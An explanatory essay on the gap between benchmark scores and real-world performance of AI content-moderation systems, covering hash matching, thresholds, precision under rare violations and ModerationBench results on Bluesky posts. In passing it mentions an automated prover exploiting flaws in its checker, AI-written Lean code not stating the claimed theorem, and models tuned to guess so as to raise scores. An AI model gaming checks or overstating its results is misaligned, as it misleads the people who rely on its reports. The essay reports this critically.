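# Why AI systems that do well on benchmarks can fail at open-ended work: the case of content moderation

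## What content moderation is and how its software is scored

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, limits or leaves up. Software now does much of this work. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes systems that decide nearly every item in their scope, except where the law requires a human to decide, while staff check a sample of the decisions to estimate how many are right. AI moderation systems often do much better on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method) than on a live platform. The gap has several causes, most of which also occur in other kinds of work.

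The European Union's Digital Services Act defines moderation as detecting, identifying and addressing material that conflicts with a platform's terms, as paraphrased in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). Those terms can be very long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,400 at X, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A post that breaks the rules is called a violation. Meta sorts its responses to violations under "remove, reduce and inform", so it may delete a post or leave it up with a smaller audience or a warning.

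### One post, from upload to appeal

When a user uploads a photograph, the platform can first check whether it matches a file it has already banned. A hash function turns the photograph into a short string of characters, called a hash, which the platform compares with the hashes of banned files. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, distinguishes two kinds of hash function. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so changing one pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash gives similar strings for similar images, so it also catches resized copies, though an attacker can sometimes build a harmless-looking file that matches a banned one. Outside organizations keep shared databases of hashes, which let many platforms remove a file once any of them has identified it.

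Matching works best where context hardly matters, and child sexual abuse images are the clearest case. Elsewhere, images that look alike can mean different things. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of it has the same headline, with a computer's menu bar along the top. A third image looks almost identical to the original, but two changed words make its headline true. A match loose enough to catch the screenshot also removes the image with the true headline.

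If the photograph matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. This process is easiest to observe on Bluesky, which publishes its moderation labels as an open log. According to Singh and colleagues, Bluesky sends images to a commercial service, Hive, which returns scores between 0 and 1 for about a hundred visual categories. A separate program, Automod, converts the scores into labels using fixed rules. For instance, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the label "self-harm", and by default users see a warning before the post. The label "porn" hides the post altogether unless a user has changed the setting.

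The scores and the rules can fail independently. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that this system had missed. Hive gave 22 of them a fairly high score in a category that Automod uses, but the score was below the threshold. The other 14 had high scores only in categories for which Automod has no rule. A more accurate classifier might have caught some of the 22, but catching the other 14 would arguably have required a new rule.

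A common way to divide moderation between software and people is to set two score thresholds. The software acts on its own on posts above the upper threshold, leaves alone those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse this arrangement in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. How wide to make the middle band depends partly on the cost of human review, and their simulations show regions where more review adds hardly any accuracy. Kayyali (2025) explains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that hate speech classifiers have worked in roughly this way, with a modest score enough for review and only a very high one enough for automatic removal. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that companies that buy scores from a commercial moderation service have to choose the thresholds themselves.

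Human review is slow. On Bluesky in 2025, the median "porn" label arrived within seconds of the post, while the median "rude" label, which people apply, took 8.4 days. By then, most people who would read the post had presumably already done so. Moderators there mostly review posts that users have reported, because there are too many posts for them to read every one.

Finally, the user may appeal. Bluesky staff mostly applied the platform's label for suggestive art on appeal, when artists and others objected that the software had misclassified a drawing or painting. People who appeal are not a random sample of people whose posts were removed, so the number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of all wrongful removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* argues that it does set a minimum, because each reversal is a mistake the platform has conceded, and differences in who appeals can only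 make the count too low.

### From word lists to written rules

The first moderation software looked for forbidden words, and users could evade it with a small misspelling. Later software looked for copies of known files, such as YouTube's Content ID for copyright in 2007 and Microsoft's PhotoDNA for child abuse images in 2009. Both methods could find only what someone had already identified.

In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and within days the company announced new classifiers for extremist content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) credits transformers with better detection of sarcasm and coded language, because they represent a word together with the words around it. EFF, the digital rights group, dates the general reliance on AI for moderation to 2020, when the pandemic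 cut the number of human moderators as social media use surged.

To build a classifier, a platform's staff write guidelines, annotators label posts according to them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The training uses only the labeled posts, not the written policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so a changed rule requires new labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collects them. Policy staff label a few hundred posts, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

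An LLM moderator avoids most of this wait. It is a large language model that is given a post and the platform's written rules, and judges whether the post breaks them. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), experts label a small set of posts, compare the model's labels with their own, and rewrite the policy wherever a disagreement reveals an ambiguity. OpenAI said this cut the wait from months to hours. LLM moderators still use a threshold. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to "violation".

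Models that work directly from the policy have drawbacks. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform such a model, which was also too slow and expensive to run on every post. Its engineers used small classifiers to choose which posts the model would check. Palla and colleagues add that trivial changes to the prompt, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the output. Companies are nonetheless moving toward such models. Meta began moving enforcement to more advanced AI systems in 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, Google's widely used classifier for abusive comments, citing lower demand for a standalone tool.

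### Training data, test data and benchmarks

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces machine learning to "one simple trick", which is to split the data in two. Developers may use the training set however they like. They then score the finished model on the test set, which they keep out of training because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. A benchmark turns this into a public contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts as a defined problem, a standard dataset split for training and evaluation, a scoring rule and a leaderboard.

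ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues built to test language models that also accept images, shows how much the share of violations depends on how posts are chosen. It holds 4,000 posts from Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They found violations in 2.7 per cent of posts drawn at random, 83.7 per cent of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 34.6 per cent of unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and none of the posts from verified organisations. The platform, rules and judges were the same for all four groups, but the distribution (how often each kind of input, and each correct answer to it, occurs) was different.

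### Counting right and wrong decisions

In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 10 are violations. The prevalence, here the share of posts that are violations, is 1 per cent. A classifier gives every post a score, and the platform flags posts whose scores are at or above a threshold. A flagged violation is a true positive, a flagged harmless post is a false positive, and a missed violation is a false negative.

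| Threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | undefined | 0.00 | – | 99.0% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 99.3% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 98.7% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 91.8% |
| Flag everything | 10 | 990 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.0% |

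Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. At a threshold of 0.80, the system flags 15 posts, six of which are violations, so precision is 6/15, or 0.40. Recall is the share of all violations that the system flags, which at this threshold is 6/10, or 0.60. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, as it does at each step down the table. Precision also falls when violations become rarer, even if the classifier does not change.

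Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that are correct, and it is very misleading when violations are rare. Google warns in its online machine learning course that if 1 per cent of cases are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate and useless. In the table, flagging nothing is more accurate than using the 0.80 threshold, even though that threshold catches six violations out of ten. Kayyali adds that when a platform tells a legislator its classifier is "99% accurate", it might mean accuracy, precision or recall, which measure very different things.

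F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two. At the 0.50 threshold, their ordinary average is 0.50, while F1 is 0.18. But F1 can also obscure which kinds of errors the software makes. It is nearly the same at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.80, although at 0.95 the software misses seven violations in ten and flags no harmless posts, while at 0.80 it misses four and wrongly flags nine harmless posts. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a wrongful removal, which F1 does not take into account.

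Average precision takes the choice of threshold out of the score. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Using only the table's rows, one multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results:

(0.30 × 1.00) + (0.30 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.10) + (0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45

A real calculation uses every distinct score instead of four steps. A perfect ranking of the posts would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.01, which is the prevalence. Average precision is therefore a fair way to compare how well two classifiers rank posts. But a platform has to run its classifier at a single threshold, and high average precision doesn't guarantee good results at that threshold.

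Measuring precision and recall on a real platform takes a lot of manual work. Precision only requires checking posts that the system has flagged. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, drawn almost equally from nine labels, and agreed with the label on 83.7 per cent of them. Recall requires someone to find the violations that the system missed. Singh and colleagues read 1,000 random posts, judged 27 to be violations, and found that Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 0.222. This figure is rough because there were so few violations, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.41. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 973 posts, so its accuracy on the sample was 97.9 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent for a system that labelled nothing.

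### From the test to the platform

A test score measures how well the software does on the posts in the test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it can also estimate performance on new posts, but only if the test posts played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough for the average to be reliable. Even then, the estimate covers only new posts from that same distribution. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, which someone has to state and defend.

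Platforms routinely use test scores to predict how a system will handle next month's posts, in other languages, and in combination with thresholds, reviewers and appeals. But Gabani (2026) found in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* that much of the published work on language models for moderation and fraud detection tests the model by itself. Of the 14 sources on moderation in that survey, four gave evidence on speed, cost or efficiency. This leaves open what a platform can expect in use from a system with a high test score.

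## What separates a closed task from an open-ended one

How far a platform can rely on a test score depends partly on the kind of task. A closed task has inputs from a stable source, a fully specified goal and results that someone can check. An open-ended task lacks one or more of these features, so it often involves new kinds of cases, unclear goals or disputed results. Two other features affect how well software learns a task and how long it stays good at it. The first is how quickly developers find out whether each answer was right. The second is whether people adapt to the software and so change the inputs it receives, as spammers do when a filter blocks their messages.

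Difficulty doesn't determine whether a task is closed or open-ended, since some closed tasks are too hard for almost every human and some open-ended tasks are easy for anyone who knows the context.

### Five tasks compared

| Task | Source of inputs | Goal | Check | Feedback | Who adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Positions that fixed rules allow | Win | Count the score | Unlimited | The opponent, within the rules |
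| Proving a theorem in a formal language | One exact statement | Derive it from the axioms | A program checks every step | On every attempt | Nobody, unless the prover exploits a flaw in the checker |
| Matching known abuse images | Uploads and a list of banned files | Find copies of listed files | Compare the files | Plentiful | People who alter files |
| Filtering spam | Messages that change with the senders | Mostly agreed | Recipients' reports | Plentiful | Senders, constantly |
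| Judging satire | Posts that depend on local events | Disputed | No agreed procedure | Scarce | People who pass abuse off as a joke |

Go has clear rules, and a program can produce as much training data as it needs by playing against itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) noted in *A sneak peek into the book*. An opponent can adapt only by choosing among legal moves, and the program has practised against a version of itself that kept improving.

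Mathematics shows how hard a closed task can be. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, in case Lean's own logic had a flaw.

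People could therefore know that the proof was correct before they understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a guide for human readers, was 265 pages long two days after the release and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Explaining a proof is a more open-ended task than checking one, because no program can certify that a reader has understood it.

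Stating the goal can take more care than checking the result. A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people have to make sure that this is the statement they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the Lean version, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other results need more caution, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read such claims, recommends extra tests when AI wrote the code. A passage from the post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries.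 OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed so.

Matching known abuse images is a closed task because a person has already decided that each image on the list shows abuse, and the software only looks for copies. With a new photograph, the software has to make that decision itself. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a father who photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software mistook the picture for abuse, and he lost his account, with more than a decade of contacts, emails and photographs. No list of known files could have contained a picture he had just taken, and whether it was abusive depended on why he took it.

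Spam filtering has features of both closed and open-ended tasks. Recipients mostly agree on what spam is, and their reports give developers a steady supply of corrections, but senders can see which messages get through and rewrite the rest. As a result, even an accurate score on last year's spam may be a poor predictor of how well a filter will work next month.

It can be hard to check whether a post is satire, even when some readers recognise it easily. In an invented example, a post in a town's online group says that somebody should drown the mayor in the new fountain, which has been dry since it opened. Residents would get the joke at once, but a reviewer in another country might see a threat. The platform could ask the residents, but some might say that the post should be removed anyway because the mayor has had real threats this year. No procedure settles whether to remove the post the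 way counting the score settles a game of Go.

### Simon's ill-structured problems

The distinction between closed and open-ended tasks is similar to the one Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, drew between well-structured and ill-structured problems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. A machine can apply a definite test to any proposed solution. The solver can represent every situation that might arise, every move it might consider, and all the knowledge it might acquire. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver can predict the effects exactly. All of this takes a practical amount of computation.

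Even theorem proving and chess fell short of this standard. Someone looking for a proof may borrow an idea from a very different proof, so nobody can list the relevant knowledge in advance. Finding a proof is therefore ill structured in Simon's sense, even though checking one is not. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no program could calculate it. Programs used an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score could still lose the game.

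Designing a house was even less well structured. There is no definite test of a good house, and no complete list of the materials and shapes an architect might consider. Simon argued that architects cope by dividing the work into small problems with clearer answers, such as designing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside. Each part may be well structured while the whole is not, and a solution to one part can undo an earlier solution to another.

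Simon concluded that the boundary is vague, and that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Platforms do a lot of this preparation. They use lists of banned files, score thresholds and written policies to replace a broad aim, such as keeping users safe, with questions that software can answer. The software may answer those questions very well while the platform still fails to achieve the aim, because the questions leave part of it out.

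Simon also saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would require a new kind of AI. Four decades later, Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, found support for the claim that the same principles apply to all problems, though differently as problems become less structured. The distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems is therefore a poor guide to what AI will never do, and is more useful for judging how much we can conclude from a test score.

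### What a fixed distribution guarantees

If the inputs come from a stable source, a test score has a known margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives one. For n independent test cases, each marked right or wrong, and any margin t:

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For 95 per cent confidence, one sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t:

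t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 cases, measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

This result holds for any model and any kind of question, however hard, but only under the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for any test score. The cases must be fresh, independent, and drawn from the distribution on which the model will work. Choosing the best of many models on the same test widens the margin. For 1,000 models, all fixed before the test, it grows from 1.4 points to 2.3.

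A change in where the cases come from can matter far more. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of literal posts and 60 per cent of ironic ones. If a tenth of the test posts are ironic, its true accuracy on posts from that source is 91.5 per cent. On a forum where half the posts are ironic, it is 77.5 per cent. This 14-point drop is ten times the margin of error, and a larger test from the original source would only make the estimate of the 91.5 per cent figure more precise.

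Many benchmarks do not meet the sampling condition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1 per cent used random sampling for any of their questions, while 12.3 per cent relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, a mathematics exam that many AI benchmarks reuse, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

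Even a perfect random sample does not guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. Suppose a test of "detecting hate speech" consists of posts with slurs, all hateful, and posts without slurs, all harmless. A classifier that reacts only to slurs would get full marks. Hoeffding's inequality would give a narrow margin of error for that score, but the test would have measured only the ability to spot slurs. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 per cent of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

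### Why scores need not carry over

The general argument for expecting a gap between benchmarks and use has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training improves most what developers can specify and grade.
2. Benchmarks consist largely of tasks that developers can specify and grade.
3. Real use differs from benchmarks in ways that affect performance.
4. Therefore, a high score need not carry over to real use.

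In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify the results. This is because, in reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei thinks this works best when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks quality and ranks answers by degree instead of passing or failing them.

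Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular ones have the first four of these properties. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the history of benchmarks alone can't show that verifiability made the difference. If almost every popular benchmark is easy to verify, there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with.

Benchmarks mostly use tasks with a single right answer. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3 per cent of benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with an answer key, and 40.7 per cent used only this method. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. But some benchmarks include work without a single right answer. About one in six used a language model as a judge for at least some answers, and 13.0 per cent used human ratings.

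An answer key can also make an open-ended task look closed. ModerationBench, for example, has one correct answer for every post because a third researcher settled the cases where two others disagreed. This allows exact scoring but doesn't make the disputed cases any less debatable.

Real use can differ from the test set without affecting accuracy, so whether a difference matters has to be established for each task. A test set might contain three times as many pictures of dogs as the platform does, which would be harmless if the classifier were equally accurate on all pictures. In the example of ironic posts, accuracy dropped by 14 points because irony was 40 points more common on the forum than in the test set and the classifier was 35 points less accurate on ironic posts than on others (0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14). The mix of uploads hardly matters for exact matching of known files, but it probably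 matters for most other moderation, because classifiers are rarely equally accurate on every kind of post.

The conclusion is modest. It gives no estimate of the size of the gap, and it leaves room for scores that do carry over.

### Whether broad training closes the gap

People often reply that broadly trained models generalise, so practice on graded tasks also improves ungraded abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2022 that progress in Go and face recognition does not transfer to other domains. That was a fair description of programs that each did one thing, but today's general-purpose language models, such as Claude, learn from a very wide range of text and tasks.

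In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the reply directly. They trained copies of a small language model by the same method, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics, with a program checking its final answers. Another practised open-ended chat, with scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers then tested both copies on mathematics problems and chat requests. For the chat requests, they measured how often another AI system judged the copy's answer better than a reference answer.

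| Model | Mathematics (MATH500), % correct | Chat (AlpacaEval 2), % of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Trained on mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Trained on chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model better at chat, which supports the reply, but the gain was less than half the gain from training on chat. Adding more questions with checkable answers hardly helped. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, won only 30.3 per cent of the chat comparisons.

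The results in mathematics challenge the claim that training needs checkable answers, because the copy trained on chat nearly matched the other copy without using an answer key. However, a reward model scored every reply during its training. Reward models extend grading to tasks without a single right answer, so the premise still holds if "grade" includes such scores. The experiment used small models and short exchanges, and it measured open-ended ability with a benchmark scored by an AI judge. It therefore shows that skills transfer between kinds of test, but not that they transfer to actual use.

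Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for general abilities in benchmark scores. Larger models do better on most tests, so methods borrowed from human intelligence testing tend to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size. Kearns built a statistical model that separates the two. In it, size affects a language model's abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on the relation between size and performance. Scores therefore appear to contain information about abilities that extend beyond a single test. But the unseen tests were also benchmarks, so the result cannot show how well those abilities carry over to a live platform.

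### Errors in both directions

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do.

Benchmarks may overstate what AI systems can do, partly because a task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Some platforms are used for both testing and training. Even when developers keep the test questions secret, the training questions may closely resemble them, and sometimes the test questions leak. Developers may also favour habits that raise a system's scores but make it less useful. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits uncertainty, but a doctor may be worse off with its advice. Benchmarks also mostly leave out the unclear instructions and unexpected events of real work.

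A test can understate a system's ability when the system fails for unrelated reasons. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, may be able to do a job on the web but fail the test because a website requires proof that the user is human. Answer formats can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the original model reasoned correctly but wrote the answer in the wrong form on 1.8 per cent of the mathematics problems. Budgets also limit testing. Having agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000, and few researchers could afford hundreds of tests at that price.

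A moderation benchmark might overstate a classifier's ability because the test posts resemble its training posts, and also understate it because each post appears without the surrounding conversation, which the classifier could read on the live platform. These errors need not cancel out, and the score alone doesn't show which is larger.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent a few long tasks in realistic settings, help it past incidental obstacles, and study the record of what it did. In one trial, an agent published a simple app in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. These evaluations are good at showing what a system can do under favourable conditions, which is useful for early warning of, say, automated spam. They show much less about how often the system succeeds, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that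 a handful of runs cannot reliably rank one agent above another. A platform choosing moderation software mostly needs to know how it will perform on an ordinary day, over millions of posts, which still requires a large random sample of those posts.

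## Rare violations and the fall in precision on ordinary posts

Very few posts on a platform usually break its rules, but in many moderation benchmarks a large share of the posts do. A classifier can therefore have much lower precision on the platform than in the test, even if it is just as accurate on posts that break the rules and on posts that don't.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a system checks N posts, and the prevalence p is the share of those posts that are violations. There are pN violations, and a system with recall r flags rpN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N posts are harmless. The share of harmless posts that the system flags is its false positive rate, f, so it wrongly flags f(1 − p)N posts. Precision is the number of flagged violations divided by the number of flagged posts, and N cancels out:

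precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 posts, for a system that catches 67 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of harmless posts.

| Prevalence (share of posts) | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33,500 | 750 | 98% |
| 2.7% | 1,809 | 1,460 | 55% |
| 0.7% | 469 | 1,490 | 24% |
| 0.29% | 194 | 1,496 | 11% |

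The error rates are the same in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the number of wrongly flagged posts only doubles, but the number of violations falls by a factor of 172.

The formula also gives the false positive rate that a platform would need to reach a given precision. For half of the flagged posts to be violations, f must equal rp/(1 − p). At a prevalence of 0.7 per cent and the same recall, the system could flag at most one harmless post in about 210. For 90 per cent precision, it could flag at most one in about 1,900. A platform can lower f by raising the threshold, but this usually lowers recall too.

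Rarity also makes testing laborious. Estimating a recall of about 0.67 to within five percentage points takes roughly 340 violations. Finding that many by random sampling would require labelling about 12,600 posts at a prevalence of 2.7 per cent, or about 117,000 at 0.29 per cent. Researchers who build benchmarks therefore have good reason to seek out violations instead of sampling at random, but precision on the resulting dataset is a poor guide to precision on the platform.

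### Four sets of Bluesky posts

ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues released in September 2026, shows the effect on real posts. Its four sets of 1,000 posts come from the same platform, but the share that are violations ranges from none to 83.7 per cent.

The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from Bluesky's public feed between March and December 2025. For the random set, they drew the same number of posts from each month. For the moderated set, they drew posts that Bluesky had already labelled, balanced across nine labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat". The near-moderated set consists of posts that Bluesky's moderation may have missed. To find them, the researchers converted 40 million posts into lists of numbers, so that similar posts had similar numbers, and looked for the unlabelled post closest to each moderated one. The safe set comes from 194 verified accounts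 of news outlets, universities, governments and similar organisations.

Before labelling the sets, two of the researchers tried Bluesky's definitions on 100 posts and wrote rules for the difficult cases. They judged text and images together, but without replies, links or the rest of the conversation. None of the labels came from professional moderators. The two researchers at first disagreed about 31 posts in the random set, more than the 27 they finally counted as violations.

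They then gave Bluesky's full policy to several general-purpose models that can read both text and images. The table shows the four they examined most closely, along with Shieldstral, a small model built to check content against whatever policy it receives. The last row shows the calculated score for flagging every post.

| System | Precision, random | Recall, random | F1, random | F1, near-moderated | F1, moderated |
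|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Flagging everything | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

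The high scores on the moderated set are nearly useless, because a program that flags every post scores 0.91 there and Gemini scores 0.92. Shieldstral looks as good as the others on this set, but it flagged 34 per cent of the random posts, and only one in 14 of those was a violation. It also flagged 7 per cent of the safe posts, while the four general-purpose models in the table flagged none.

Prevalence explains only part of Gemini's fall in F1 from 0.92 to 0.60. With Gemini's recall and false positive rate from the random set, the formula gives a precision above 0.99 and an F1 of 0.80 at the moderated set's prevalence. The rest of the difference comes from the posts themselves. Gemini caught 97 per cent of the violations in the moderated set but only 67 per cent in the random set, probably because violations that Bluesky has already caught tend to be clearer.

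The harmless posts in the two sets also differ. Gemini's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts in the moderated set, compared with about 1.5 per cent of those in the random set. Bluesky had labelled every harmless post in the moderated set, but the researchers judged them acceptable, so they are likely to be borderline cases. A false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of harmless posts as well as the classifier, and a rate measured on one mix cannot safely be used in the formula for another.

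### How far to trust the comparison with Bluesky

Only the random set allows a fair comparison with Bluesky's own system. The moderated set was built from posts Bluesky had labelled and the near-moderated set from posts it had not, so its recall had to be 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The random set is too small to show whether Gemini is really better than Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download and run. Gemma 4 had the same recall and somewhat lower precision. If Gemini caught 18 of 27 violations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.81. Its precision is about as uncertain, because it is based on some 30 flagged posts.

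Bluesky's score is also in some doubt. Majumdar and colleagues report that Bluesky had labelled 0.6 per cent of the random posts, which is six posts. Six out of 27 would give a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36, but the ModerationBench results give Bluesky a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. All the published recalls on this set fit a total of 24 violations, with three labelled by Bluesky, so some posts probably dropped out before scoring. The claim that Gemini "nearly" tripled Bluesky's F1 may therefore overstate the difference. Gemini's advantage in recall looks real on either count, since even six out of 27 gives an interval that ends at about 0.41, below the bottom of Gemini's.

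Gemini's higher F1 doesn't make it the better choice for Bluesky, because nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless, whereas every random post that Bluesky had labelled was a violation. Bluesky's feed carried about 3.7 million posts a day during the study, so a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent would mean more than 50,000 wrongly flagged posts daily. That might be tolerable if those posts only get a warning that users can click through, but much less so if they disappear. Bluesky's moderators also read mainly the posts that users report, while Gemini was run on every post in the test. Running it on all 4,000 posts with the full policy cost about $41, or one cent each. At that price, checking all of Bluesky would cost about $38,000 a day.

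The researchers also tried replacing most of the written policy with past decisions, giving the models ten typical posts for each label. Gemma 4's recall on random posts rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, so its F1 fell slightly. Gemini's scores hardly changed, though the test cost 2.7 times as much. Across ten models, the average false positive rate on random posts was 13.6 per cent with typical examples and 28.7 per cent with examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review. The most common mistake was labelling a harmless post as rude.

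### Later models on the same posts

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested two newer models, Jev and Laya, on a modified version of ModerationBench (*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, 2026). Both models take instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of writing text. Neither can read images, so the researchers replaced each image with a short machine-written description. After cleaning, 3,689 posts remained, and 30 per cent of them were violations.

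Given only the post and a question, Jev scored an F1 of 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the form of its answer. When the researchers added the five most similar posts from the benchmark, with their correct labels, its F1 rose to between 0.79 and 0.80. Laya scored between 0.42 and 0.54.

Jev's score of 0.80 doesn't mean it is better than Gemini, which scored 0.60, because Mazzoni and Failla pooled all four sets, making violations eleven times as common as among random posts. Pooling Gemini's published results in the same way gives an F1 of about 0.89. This comparison is still rough, because Gemini saw the images and the full policy.

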